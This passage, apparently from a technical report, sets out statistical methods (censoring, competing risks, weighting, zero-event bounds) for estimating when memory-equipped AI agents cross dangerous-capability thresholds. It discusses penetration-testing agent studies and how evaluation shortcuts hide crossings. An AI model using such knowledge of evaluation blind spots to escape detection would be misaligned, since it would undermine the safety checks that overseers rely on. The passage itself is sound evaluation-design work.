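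Fixing the length of every run in advance avoids the problem. Bogdanov and colleagues did this in their test of patience, censoring every agent that never claimed the reward at the same 20-step limit. Run lengths can also differ if the evaluator chooses them without looking at how the runs are going. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, counted how many responses a model gives to a prompt before the first unsafe one. They could set a larger budget of responses for some prompts, based on the prompt itself, but could not change the budget after seeing the responses. They studied unsafe text rather than a capability, but the same rule applies, so an evaluator may plan longer runs for some kinds of task stream, provided the analysis accounts for the kind of stream.

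The earlier example of fast and slow learners, with hazards of 20% and 2% per interval, shows how large the bias can be. The true crossing probability over six intervals is 42.6%. The table shows the life-table estimates a very large study would produce if some uncrossed runs stopped after the second checkpoint.

| Uncrossed runs that stop after checkpoint 2 | Estimated crossing probability |
|---|---|
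| A random half of all runs | 42.6% |
| Half of the fast learners | 36.4% |
| All of the fast learners | 26.2% |
| Half of the slow learners | 49.6% |
| All of the slow learners | 67.2% |

A token budget can bias the estimated probability of crossing because it stops some agents after fewer tasks than others. Agents that explore widely and write many notes use more tokens per task, so they run out sooner. If they also learn faster, the budget stops runs that would have crossed, and the estimate is too low. But agents stuck in a loop also use many tokens, and if the budget mainly stops those, the estimate is too high. Comparing the test scores of runs that exhausted their budget with those of the other runs can help show the direction of the bias. Limiting tasks instead of tokens removes this cause of early stopping but makes the cost less predictable.

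A token budget on the capability test itself can hide a crossing that has already happened. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. If a snapshot runs out of tokens during its test and the evaluator scores that as a fail, the run stays in the data as uncrossed even though the agent may already be above the threshold. Methods that account for early stopping can't correct this error, so the test needs a larger budget.

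Stopping agents that have stalled saves money but makes the estimate too high, because the remaining runs are the ones still learning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used such a guard within single tasks, ending an attempt when a language model judged at least three consecutive submissions equivalent. This is sensible in a benchmark, where a repeated wrong answer is unlikely to turn into a right one. In a study of crossing times, however, treating the stopped agents as censored would assume that they were as likely to cross later as the agents still making progress.

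McFadyen and colleagues also re-ran any attempt in which a single call to the model exceeded 90 minutes. In an evaluation of long runs, replacing interrupted runs like this favours agents that think briefly. It is better to keep the interrupted run as censored and add the new one to the study.

The most damaging practice is to stop a run because its score looks alarming. If every run's score looks alarming one checkpoint before the run crosses, and staff stop every run at that point, the study will record no crossings. The life table will put the crossing probability at 0%, even if every run would have crossed. *Prediction meets causal inference* discusses a medical version of this problem, in which doctors start treatment because of a patient's blood values. The outcomes of the patients who remain untreated therefore don't represent what would have happened to all the patients without treatment.

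If safety rules require staff to stop runs that give a warning, the evaluator can redefine the event as "gave a warning or crossed, whichever came first". The shutdown then comes after the event, so it doesn't censor the run. This combined event is at least as likely as crossing, so its probability is a cautious estimate of the crossing probability, though it may be very high if warnings are common.

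### Penetration-testing agents that ran out of budget

Capability studies often exclude interrupted runs. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two systems for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. In the older system, the openly available model Kimi K2.5 planned each step, and a person ran its commands without making any decisions. In the newer one, Claude Opus 4.8 worked autonomously, while a conventional program checked its plans and stored its findings.

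The main targets were three practice machines with known flaws. Without added memory, the older system broke into one of them in all five trials but stalled on the other two after completing half or slightly more of the subtasks. The newer system broke into all three in every trial included in the analysis. Because the systems differ in model, software, autonomy and memory, Lovelace and colleagues don't attribute the difference in results to any one of these.

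The paper counts a trial only if the target worked properly and the agent's own behaviour ended the run. This rule excludes crashes, refusals by the model's provider, and "a turn or decision budget that ends a still-progressing run". Excluding runs that reached their budget is fairer to the agent than scoring them as failures of reasoning, but it discards the fact that the agent used its whole budget without succeeding. The paper doesn't report how many trials ended this way.

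Treating excluded trials as right-censored can lower the estimated success rate. On one target, the newer system without added memory succeeded in all three admitted trials, taking about nine decisions on average, with a limit of 30. Suppose two more trials had reached the limit while still making progress. Excluding them gives a success rate of 100%. If they are treated as right-censored, they stay at risk throughout, so the estimated probability of not succeeding within 30 decisions is 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 40%, and the probability of success is 60%. The calculation doesn't show whether the two trials would have succeeded with a higher limit.

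Excluding uncrossed runs from a crossing study would raise the estimate, just as leaving out the 18 early stops raised the figure from 37% to 45%. Treating the uncrossed runs as censored removes that error, but the estimate can still be too low if the budget mainly stopped agents that were about to cross.

The exclusion rule also requires someone to decide whether a run was still progressing. In three exploratory runs on a harder machine, using Claude Opus 5, the newer system reached a limit of 60 decisions without breaking in. Lovelace and colleagues describe these runs as stalled because the agent kept dividing the same work into smaller pieces. But they define a stall as producing no new finding, and the agent returned to the same work each time after new evidence. Recording the runs as censored at 60 decisions avoids having to decide whether they had stalled, although the analyst must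 still consider whether their chances of breaking in later were typical.

The researchers also gave both systems an added memory layer, which kept notes on what the agent had already explored. It did not improve outcomes in either system. The newer system already succeeded every time and never repeated a task with the same objective, so there was no forgetting for the notes to prevent. The researchers tested the older system with notes only on the machine it could already break into, and the notes nearly tripled its reasoning time per step. Both systems started each trial with empty notes, so the experiment provides no evidence about notes that build up over hundreds of tasks. The researchers also measured success against one machine rather than a crossing during a long stream of work.

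### Memory collapse and other competing events

A run that stops when the money runs out could have crossed the threshold with more tasks, but a run whose memory has permanently collapsed may no longer be able to cross it. Statisticians call the collapse a competing event because it prevents the event of interest rather than just leaving it unobserved.

With a competing event, the analyst needs two hazards. The cause-specific hazard of crossing, *h*₁(*t*), is the probability that a run crosses in interval *t*, given that it had neither crossed nor collapsed before. The cause-specific hazard of collapse, *h*₂(*t*), has the same condition. The probability *R*(*t*) that neither has happened by checkpoint *t* is

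*R*(*t*) = (1 − *h*₁(1) − *h*₂(1)) × … × (1 − *h*₁(*t*) − *h*₂(*t*))

The cumulative incidence of crossing is the share of all runs that cross by checkpoint *t* when collapses also happen. To cross in interval *j*, a run must first avoid both events until then, so

*F*₁(*t*) = Σ *R*(*j* − 1) × *h*₁(*j*)

with the sum taken over the intervals up to *t*. Suppose that the hazard of crossing is 5% in each of six intervals and the hazard of collapse is 10%. The cumulative incidence of crossing is 20.8%. If the analyst treats collapses as censoring and applies the usual life table, the answer is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%.

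*Analyses of cancer incidence and other morbidities in gamma irradiated B6CF1 mice* warns of this upward bias. But the higher figure estimates a different quantity. *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* explains that a survival probability calculated from one cause's hazard describes a hypothetical world without the other risks.

The figure a developer needs depends on whether deployed agents will also collapse. If they collapse at the same rate and users can't restore a backup, 20.8% of them should cross. If the developer plans to fix the fault before release, 26.5% is more relevant, provided that the collapsed runs would otherwise have had the same hazard of crossing as the rest. But if the runs that collapse are those with very large memories, they may have been the closest to crossing, and 26.5% would then be too low.

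*Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* notes that cumulative incidence is useful for prediction and has no one-to-one relationship with the cause-specific hazard. For example, a repair that cuts the hazard of collapse from 10% to 2% raises the cumulative incidence of crossing from 20.8% to 25.2%, even though the hazard of crossing stays at 5%. The cause-specific hazard is therefore better for testing whether a new memory program makes crossing itself more likely, while the cumulative incidence shows what share of copies will cross in practice.

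After a memory reset, unlike a collapse, the agent can start learning again, so an evaluator who stops counting at the reset will miss later crossings. One solution is to keep the run at risk and count its total tasks across resets, which gives the right answer for a deployment that has resets at the same rate. Another is to treat the reset as censoring and begin a new record at time zero. This estimates how likely an agent is to cross during an uninterrupted stretch of use, and is more useful if the deployment will have fewer resets than the test, or regular ones as a safety rule. It still requires that the resets be unrelated to how close the agent was to crossing. A partial reset that leaves the skill library intact doesn't return the agent to time zero.

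Records of crossings should be kept outside the agent's own memory. In one exploratory run by Lovelace and colleagues, a computer crashed and the system reverted to an earlier state, which deleted an attack task the agent had already selected. A rollback like this could also erase the only record of a crossing.

### Giving more weight to the runs that continued

When early stopping depends on things the evaluator has measured, inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting can correct for it by giving more weight to runs that continued when similar runs were likely to stop. In a constructed example, 40 uncrossed runs reach a checkpoint, 20 busy and 20 quiet. A token budget then stops ten of the busy runs. In the next interval, four of the ten remaining busy runs and one of the 20 quiet runs cross. The unweighted hazard is 5/30, or 16.7%. Because only half of the busy runs continued, each remaining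 one counts twice, and the weighted hazard is (4 × 2 + 1)/(10 × 2 + 20), or 22.5%.

For a whole study, *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes a method that uses the same one-row-per-interval layout as the hazard model:

1. Fit a logistic regression for the probability that a run stops at each checkpoint, using its starting characteristics and its latest measurements.
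2. For each run still going, calculate the probability of continuing past each checkpoint so far, and multiply these probabilities together.
3. Use one divided by that product as the run's weight in the life table or hazard model.

A run that had a 10% chance of stopping at one checkpoint and a 50% chance at the next would have a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.5), or 2.2.

The weights must depend on whatever links stopping to crossing. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on COVID-19 deaths in hospitals, introduces weighting with an example of 100 patients, 80 of whom go home alive before day 30. The 20 who remain each receive a weight of 5. But equal weights rest on the same assumption as the ordinary life table, that the 80 patients well enough to leave faced the same risk of death as the 20 still in hospital. Correcting the bias requires different weights for healthier and sicker patients, just as it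 does for busy and quiet agents.

The analyst therefore needs each run's reason for stopping, last completed checkpoint, test scores, tokens used and number of notes written. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* notes that the necessary information about censored people is often unavailable. Published agent evaluations have a similar gap. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources on the benchmarks they used and found that 42 did not report a token budget and 57 did not report a turn limit. If staff stop a run because its transcript "looks clever" and never record a rating, weighting cannot correct for that decision.

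Some runs of each kind must also continue. If the budget stops all 20 busy runs, none are left to represent them. If it stops 19, the remaining run has a weight of 20, and the estimate depends heavily on that run. Davidov and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens as the largest weight grows. Confidence intervals from the usual formulas can also be too narrow, because the formulas may treat one run with a weight of 20 as 20 separate runs.

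An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which runs continue. Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, do this when predicting how many steps an agent will need to complete a task. They decide by random draw whether to follow the agent up to the predicted limit, and every task has at least a minimum chance of being followed. Because they set these chances themselves, they know the weights exactly and don't have to model why runs stopped.

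The same design would work for alarming scores. If 12 runs produce such scores, the evaluator could choose three at random to continue in a secure environment and give each a weight of 4. If two of the three crossed, that would suggest that about eight of the 12 would cross if all were continued. With so few runs the estimate is very rough, but it is far more informative than stopping all 12 and recording no crossings.

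### Limits that assume nothing about the stopped runs

When nobody knows why runs stopped, the analyst can calculate the lowest and highest crossing probabilities that the data allow. In the constructed study, 10 of the 40 runs crossed and 18 stopped early. If none of the 18 would have crossed by 300 tasks, the probability is 10/40, or 25%. If all 18 would have, it is 28/40, or 70%. These limits describe only the 40 runs, so they leave out the sampling error in estimating the probability for a wider population of agents.

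Neither extreme is likely, so the next table covers values in between. It multiplies the stopped runs' later hazards by different factors and leaves the other runs' results unchanged.

| Later hazard of the 18 stopped runs | Crossed by 300 tasks |
|---|---|
| None would cross | 25% |
| Half that of the continuing runs | 31% |
| The same | 37% |
| Double | 47% |
| Triple | 54% |
| All would cross | 70% |

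A developer who wants to rely on the 37% figure should explain why the stopped runs were not, for example, twice as likely to cross. A record of why each run stopped can make this much easier. Suppose server failures unrelated to the agents' behavior stopped the nine runs that ended after 200 or 250 tasks. The analyst can apply the ordinary assumption to those nine, which adds about 1.7 expected crossings, and keep the worst-case treatment for the other nine. This narrows the range from 25–70% to 29–52%. Each further run with a documented, harmless reason for stopping would narrow it by up to another 2.5 percentage points.

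## Bounding the crossing probability within the tested horizon

An inability argument usually rests on a study in which no run crossed the threshold. The life table then gives a crossing probability of 0% with no margin of error, so the evaluator needs another way to calculate an upper limit.

In a constructed example, 60 separate runs all complete 300 tasks and none of them crosses. If each run crosses with probability *p*, one run stays clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all 60 stay clean with probability (1 − *p*)^60. When *p* is 2%, that happens in 30% of studies, so a clean result would be unremarkable. When *p* is 10%, it happens in only 0.2%. The conventional limit is the value of *p* at which a clean study would have a 5% chance:

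(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 60 runs, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that at most 4.9% of such agents cross within 300 tasks. If the 60 runs had branched from six lineages, a cautious evaluator would count them as six runs, and the bound would rise to 39%.

The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/*n*. This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 60 runs, it gives 5%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it. They looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the number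 of patients in the series.

### How many clean runs a bound needs

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of clean runs needed for a chosen bound.

| Bound | Clean runs | Tasks, at 300 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 17,700 |
| 1% | 299 | 89,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 898,500 |

Testing adds to the cost. With 40 attempts every 50 tasks, the 0.1% bound also needs about 719,000 test attempts.

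These run counts are sufficient only if no run crosses the threshold. Even when the true crossing probability is a tenth of the bound, about 26% of studies will record at least one crossing and fail to establish the bound. An evaluator can plan for this by allowing one crossing from the start, which raises the number of runs needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 93. At a true probability of 0.5%, the 93-run study establishes the bound 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the 59-run study.

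The evaluator has to choose between these plans in advance. If the evaluator starts with 59 runs and extends the study to 93 only after a crossing, an agent with a true crossing probability of 5% has a 7.5% chance of passing.

### What the 95% leaves out

The 4.9% is the highest crossing probability that 60 clean runs do not rule out, and the true value could be zero. The 95% is not the probability that the true value lies below 4.9%, because calculating that probability requires a prior, meaning a view about *p* from before the study.

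The error rate applies to a single study chosen in advance. A developer might instead try 20 memory programs, follow 60 runs of each, and release one that had no crossings. If all 20 had a true crossing probability of 5% per run, the chance that at least one would have no crossings is 61%, and readers couldn't tell from the released program's results that the developer had tested 19 others. Judging a bound therefore requires knowing how many versions the developer tested.

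*Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* uses the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% error between the two ends and so gives a higher bound. For 60 clean runs, the bound is 6.0%, compared with 4.9% for a one-sided interval. A safety claim needs only an upper limit, so the one-sided bound is appropriate, but a report should state which it uses.

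### Crossings that the tests missed

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug trial found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to agents, because a run that crossed but never passed a test looks clean. If the tests catch a fraction *s* of the runs that cross, the study really puts a bound on *s* × *p*. Dividing by *s* gives the bound on *p*:

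*p* ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/*n*))/*s*

If the tests catch 68% of crossings, as the eight-out-of-ten test does when it has only one chance, 4.9% becomes 7.2%.

A crossing that lasts two checkpoints has a 90% chance of detection, which would make the bound 5.4%. The longer test, with a pass mark of 28 out of 40, detects 96% of crossings at a single checkpoint and gives a bound of 5.1%.

The detection rate is also uncertain. If experts judged 25 snapshots capable and 17 of those passed the routine test, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 46.5%. The evaluator can use one 97.5% limit for the detection rate and another for the probability of a detected crossing, so that the chance that either limit is wrong is at most 5%. The bound is then 6.0% divided by 0.465, or about 13%. Checking more snapshots may therefore improve the bound with fewer resources than adding runs.

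### How much of the bound comes from the prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution for *p* and updates it with the results. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). After *n* clean runs, the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 60 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/61), or 4.8%. If the reader accepts the prior, the analyst can say that *p* has a 95% probability of being below that bound.

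The result is close to the earlier bound, but other priors can give very different answers:

| Prior | 95% bound before the study | After 60 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 95% | 4.8% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 99.4% | 3.1% |
| Beta(1, 60) | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Beta(1, 600) | 0.50% | 0.45% |

In the last row, the developer was already 95% sure before the study that *p* was below 0.5%, and the study lowered that bound only to 0.45%. A Beta(1, 600) prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 599 imaginary clean runs. A safety case that reports 0.45% should also show the middle column, so that readers can see how little the tests contributed.

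The first two priors are both meant to express ignorance, yet their bounds differ by more than a third. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that this disagreement is typical when no events have occurred, and argues for using real prior knowledge instead. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical scans and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in 0.15% of patients, and someone who expects the new one to be similar might be 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. With that prior, the limit falls to 0.11%.

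They also warn that a cautious estimate can make a later calculation less cautious. One researcher's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder on a test that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. Her estimated chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three for the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the average of the updated distribution, which gave a lower rate and so made the positive result more convincing. Likewise, an evaluator who assumes the highest plausible rate of false passes may dismiss a real crossing as luck.

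Their case for informative priors is persuasive when there is a relevant track record, as there was for the contrast agent, but a new memory program rarely has one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered how far past successes can support a claim about new software. If a development method has succeeded on all *n* previous products, with no other information, the expected probability of success on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes that is 6/7, far too low to justify a prior like Beta(1, 600).

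They found a similar limit for testing. Their model assumes a program fails at an unknown constant rate. After 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer with no prior opinion should give even odds that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free. Counting runs instead of hours gives almost the same result. If 60 agents have all stayed clean for 300 tasks, a uniform prior gives a probability of 61/121, or 50.4%, that another 60 will too.

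An observer who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they believed nearly the same thing beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the necessary prior already gave the program a 46% chance of lasting that long. They preferred Bayesian methods but noted that classical ones lead to the same conclusion.

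Faster computers have since made much longer tests feasible. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, pointed out that doubts about the test equipment and the scoring matter more in longer tests. For example, 2,995 clean runs give a bound of 0.1%, but a 2% chance that a software fault records every pass as a fail would matter much more. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

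### From one agent to many

A bound that sounds reassuring for one agent may be useless for a fleet. If *N* deployed copies cross independently, the probability that at least one crosses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With 100 copies and *p* at 4.9%, this is 99.3%. The clean study can't rule out a probability that high, but it doesn't show that a crossing is that likely. Averaging over the possible values of *p* with a uniform prior gives 1 − 61/161, or 62%, which is a better guide to what a developer should expect.

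Substituting the bound for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(*N*/*n*). A developer that deploys as many copies as it tested therefore can't rule out a 95% chance of at least one crossing. Ruling out a chance above 5% takes about 58.4 clean runs per deployed copy, or about 5,840 runs for 100 copies and 584,000 for 10,000.

Small risks also add up across many aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that catastrophic failures of an aircraft system occur less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets this requirement can still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years.

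Evaluators can often use the union bound instead of the formula for independent copies. Under this bound, the probability of at least one crossing is at most *N* × *p*, however the copies' crossings are related. For 100 copies at 4.9%, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative. At small probabilities, though, the two formulas give nearly the same result. Keeping the bound below 5% for 100 copies takes 5,990 clean runs, compared with 5,840 if the copies are assumed to be independent. If the copies have different crossing probabilities, the bound is the sum of those probabilities.

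Copies that share a memory store are not independent, because one decisive note can reach all of them. In the extreme case, either all of them cross or none do, so with *p* at 4.9% the probability of at least one crossing is only 4.9%. The expected number of crossings among 100 copies is still 4.9, but it now comes from a 4.9% chance that all 100 cross.

Sharing memory also changes *p*, and the union bound can't correct for that. If 100 copies each complete 300 tasks, their shared memory receives notes from 30,000 tasks, but no memory in the 60 test runs held notes from more than 300. Each test run of a product with shared memory must therefore simulate the whole fleet, and a 5% bound requires 59 simulated fleets with no crossing, or 1.77 million tasks.

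Copies with separate stores can also fail together. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Similarly, any copy that does certain kinds of work may learn the dangerous skill, and many customers could start assigning the same new kind of task in the same month.

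Combining several bounds can also give an overly pessimistic result, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. If the same 60 runs are tested for four dangerous capabilities and cross none of the thresholds, adding the four bounds gives 19%. The analyst can instead treat "crossed at least one" as a single event. That event occurred in none of the 60 runs, so its bound is still 4.9%.

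### When some runs crossed or stopped early

If all the runs finish and *x* of them cross, the exact bound is the value of *p* at which a study would have a 5% chance of recording *x* or fewer crossings. For 60 runs:

| Crossings | Observed share | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% |

When crossings are not very rare, a bound close to the true rate requires many more runs. *How many to sample*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates that if the true rate is 5%, an expected upper limit of 7.5% requires a sample of 312.

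When some runs are censored, the analyst needs an upper limit on the crossing probability, 1 − *S*(*t*). In the earlier 40-run study, the life table estimated this probability at 37%, and the log-log method gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 55%. The method uses Greenwood's formula, which *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* says underestimates the variance in small samples.

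An alternative is to estimate how many finished runs would give as much information as the study. The antimalarial paper describes Peto's method, which divides the number of runs that have not crossed at time *t* by the estimated survival function. For the 40-run study this is 12/0.63, or 19. Seven crossings in 19 runs would be about 37%, with an exact upper limit of 58%. That is close to 55% here, but the second method still works when no run crosses.

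Suppose that no run crosses in a 60-run study, but server failures stop 15 of the runs after 150 tasks. The survival function stays at 1, so the effective number of runs is 45 and the bound is 6.4%. The 15 shorter runs contribute nothing to this figure. Simulation shows when they could:

1. Choose a shape for the hazard, such as constant or rising.
2. Scale it up or down, and simulate many studies with the same number of runs and the same stopping times as the real one.
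3. Find the scale at which only 5% of the simulated studies have as few crossings as the real one.
4. Use the crossing probability at that scale as the bound.

If the hazard is constant, the bound is 5.5%, because a run that survives the first 150 tasks provides evidence about the next 150. If agents can cross only after 150 tasks, the bound is 6.4% again. No hazard shape gives a higher bound, so an evaluator who doesn't know the shape should use 6.4%.

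If staff stopped those 15 runs because their scores looked alarming, none of these calculations applies. The cautious choice is then to count all 15 as crossings, which raises the bound to about 36%.

The analyst should also choose the horizon before seeing the results. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* simulated 1,000 studies of 200 subjects and calculated 95% limits separately at each point in time. The limits contained the whole true survival curve in only 38.8% of the studies. An analyst who picks the most favourable point on the curve therefore can't claim the stated confidence. A bound for 300 tasks also covers every shorter horizon, since an agent can't be more likely to cross within 150 tasks than within 300.

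### Bounds that differ from one agent to another

So far, every agent has had the same bound. A developer might want a longer safe period for customers with undemanding work and a shorter one for customers whose tasks resemble security research. For their study of unsafe responses, Davidov and colleagues developed a method that gives each new prompt *X* its own lower predictive bound *L*(*X*), a number of responses that the model should reach without an unsafe one before it. The target is

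P(*T* ≥ *L*(*X*)) ≥ 90%

where *T* is the position of the first unsafe response. The probability is an average over new prompts from the same source.

The method first trains a model to predict the quantiles of *T* from the prompt. The 10% quantile, for example, is the number of responses by which 10% of first unsafe responses should have occurred. These predictions may be wrong, so the method then checks them on separate calibration prompts and chooses the highest quantile level for which the estimated share of failures stays within 10%.

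Checking a prediction of 2,000 safe responses can take 2,000 responses, which is too many to generate for every prompt. The researchers therefore randomly select which calibration prompts to follow up to their predicted limits, skip the rest, and weight each selected prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection. They set these chances to keep the weights small within the total budget, and they cap very long predictions.

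The test used 99,442 sentence openings from a collection designed to measure toxic language. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, generated about 30 million completions, and an automatic classifier labelled each as toxic or not. The method kept coverage (the share of prompts for which the bound held) close to 90% at every budget, and a larger budget allowed higher bounds. Without calibration, the predictions were too cautious on these data and not cautious enough on simulated data. A simpler way of allocating the budget produced invalid bounds when the budget was small.

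The guarantee suits agents with memory particularly well because it allows any dependence between successive responses to the same prompt, so an agent's later tasks could depend on everything it had learned earlier. To apply the method to agents, an evaluator would replace prompts with runs and describe each run by what is known at time zero, such as the starting memory and the customer's type of work. The runs would have to be independent draws from the population of deployed agents, so branches of one lineage could not count as separate runs. The evaluator would also have to set each run's length without looking at its scores. The guarantee also assumes the classifier's labels are correct, so missed crossings would make the bounds too long.

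The number of runs is a more serious obstacle. The guaranteed coverage is lower than the target by up to

√((2γ² + 5)/*m* × ln(1/δ))

where *m* is the number of calibration runs, γ is the largest weight, and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration data are misleading. With δ at 5% and every run followed to its limit, so that γ is 1, the loss for 60 runs is 59 percentage points. A 90% target then guarantees only 31%. Reducing the loss to 5 points takes about 8,400 runs. Actual coverage may be much better than the guarantee, but a safety case can't assume so.

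With 60 runs and no crossings, the simple bound does far better than calibrated bounds. It gives 95% confidence that at least 95.1% of agents complete 300 tasks without crossing the threshold, which makes 300 tasks a lower bound on their crossing time. Calibrated bounds are worth considering only when an evaluator has thousands of runs and crossing times differ greatly between customers.

Even then, 90% coverage would allow about ten of every 100 copies to cross before their bounds. The figure is also an average, so a developer who releases the agent only to customers with the longest bounds can't assume 90% coverage for that group. The evaluator can check a bound only up to the number of tasks the calibration runs covered.

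## When the deployment lasts longer than the test

The coding agent that maintains a small firm's software might complete 300 tasks in five weeks and 3,000 in a year. If 60 test runs all stop at 300 tasks without a crossing, they support the 4.9% bound only for the first five weeks. An agent that always crossed on its 301st task would pass the same study every time. Without an assumption about what happens after the last checkpoint, the upper bound for 3,000 tasks is 100%, however many 300-task runs the evaluator adds.

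Assumptions about the later hazard can lower the bound, but the answer depends heavily on which one the analyst chooses.

| Assumption about the hazard | Cumulative hazard at 3,000 tasks, relative to 300 | Upper 95% bound for 3,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 100% |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 (falling) | 5 times | 22% |
| Never rises | At most 10 times | 39% |
| Weibull, shape 2 (rising) | 100 times | 99% |

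### Where these bounds come from

The cumulative hazard, *H*(*t*), is the hazard rate added up over the first *t* tasks. If we treat time as continuous, the survival function is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−*H*(*t*))

The probability that sixty independent runs all stay clean for 300 tasks is exp(−60 × *H*(300)). Setting this to 0.05 gives *H*(300) = 2.996/60 = 0.0499, the largest value that the clean study doesn't rule out. The crossing probability is then 1 − exp(−0.0499), the familiar 4.9%.

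To extend the bound, the analyst needs to know how much larger *H* is at 3,000 tasks. The Weibull model, which engineers often use for failure times, answers this with one number, the shape *k*:

*H*(*t*) = (*t*/λ)^*k*

The scale λ cancels when we divide *H*(3,000) by *H*(300), so *H*(3,000) is 10^*k* times *H*(300). With a shape of *k* = 0.7, *H*(3,000) is 5.01 × 0.0499 = 0.250, and the bound is 1 − exp(−0.250) = 22%. With a shape of 2, it is 100 × 0.0499 = 4.99, and the bound is 99%. A shape of 1 means a constant hazard. Between task 300 and task 3,000, the hazard rate falls by half with a shape of 0.7 and rises tenfold with a shape of 2.

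If the hazard never rises, each later stretch of 300 tasks adds no more to *H* than the first did. Ten stretches then add at most 0.499, for a bound of 39%. A constant hazard reaches this limit exactly, so it is the worst case among hazards that never rise. If the hazard rises, later stretches add more than the first and 39% is too low. A Weibull shape of just 1.14 raises the bound to 50%.

The assumption applies to the overall hazard among copies that haven't crossed yet. If copies have different constant hazards, like the fast and slow learners, the overall hazard falls over time, so the 39% bound still holds.

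A weaker assumption is that the hazard may rise while the memory fills but not afterwards. Suppose the store reaches its size limit at 150 tasks. In the worst case, all of the cumulative hazard consistent with the study's results falls between tasks 150 and 300. The remaining 2,700 tasks can then add 18 times as much, which brings the total to 19 × 0.0499 and the bound to 61%. If the store fills only at 250 tasks, the bound is 94%, because each run then includes just 50 tasks with a full memory.

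Assuming a constant hazard can make the bound far too low, as in the earlier straight-line growth example with a slope SD of 0.5. If an evaluator follows 60 such runs for ten checkpoints, there is a 99.8% chance that none crosses. In that case, the constant-hazard upper bound on the share of agents that cross by checkpoint 40 is 18%, but 69% actually cross by then.

### Curves that agree until the data run out

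A study with no crossings gives no information about whether the hazard would have risen or fallen. A few crossings help, but they don't establish how the hazard behaves after the test ends. In the constructed 40-run study, the straight line in the log odds fits well and gives a crossing probability of 38% by 300 tasks. Extending the line to 500 tasks raises the probability to 97%. If the hazard instead levelled off after the sixth interval, the probability by 500 tasks would be 73%, and if it dropped to zero, the probability would stay at 38%. The three versions are identical up to 300 tasks, so no test on the existing data can distinguish between them.

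Researchers have faced this problem with real agents, but for a different event, task failure. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord examined METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so 50% becomes 25%.

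Ord's curve has one parameter where METR's has two, and he judged that it fits roughly as well overall, although he did no formal comparison. His model implies that the task length for 80% success should be 0.32 times the length for 50%. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

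Gus Hamilton later fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. He found shapes of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models, so the hazard falls as a task goes on. A shape of 0.83 would reproduce the ratio of 0.25. Constant and falling hazards may fit the data about equally well, but their predictions diverge for long tasks, where METR had few measurements. The table compares two curves with the same half-life.

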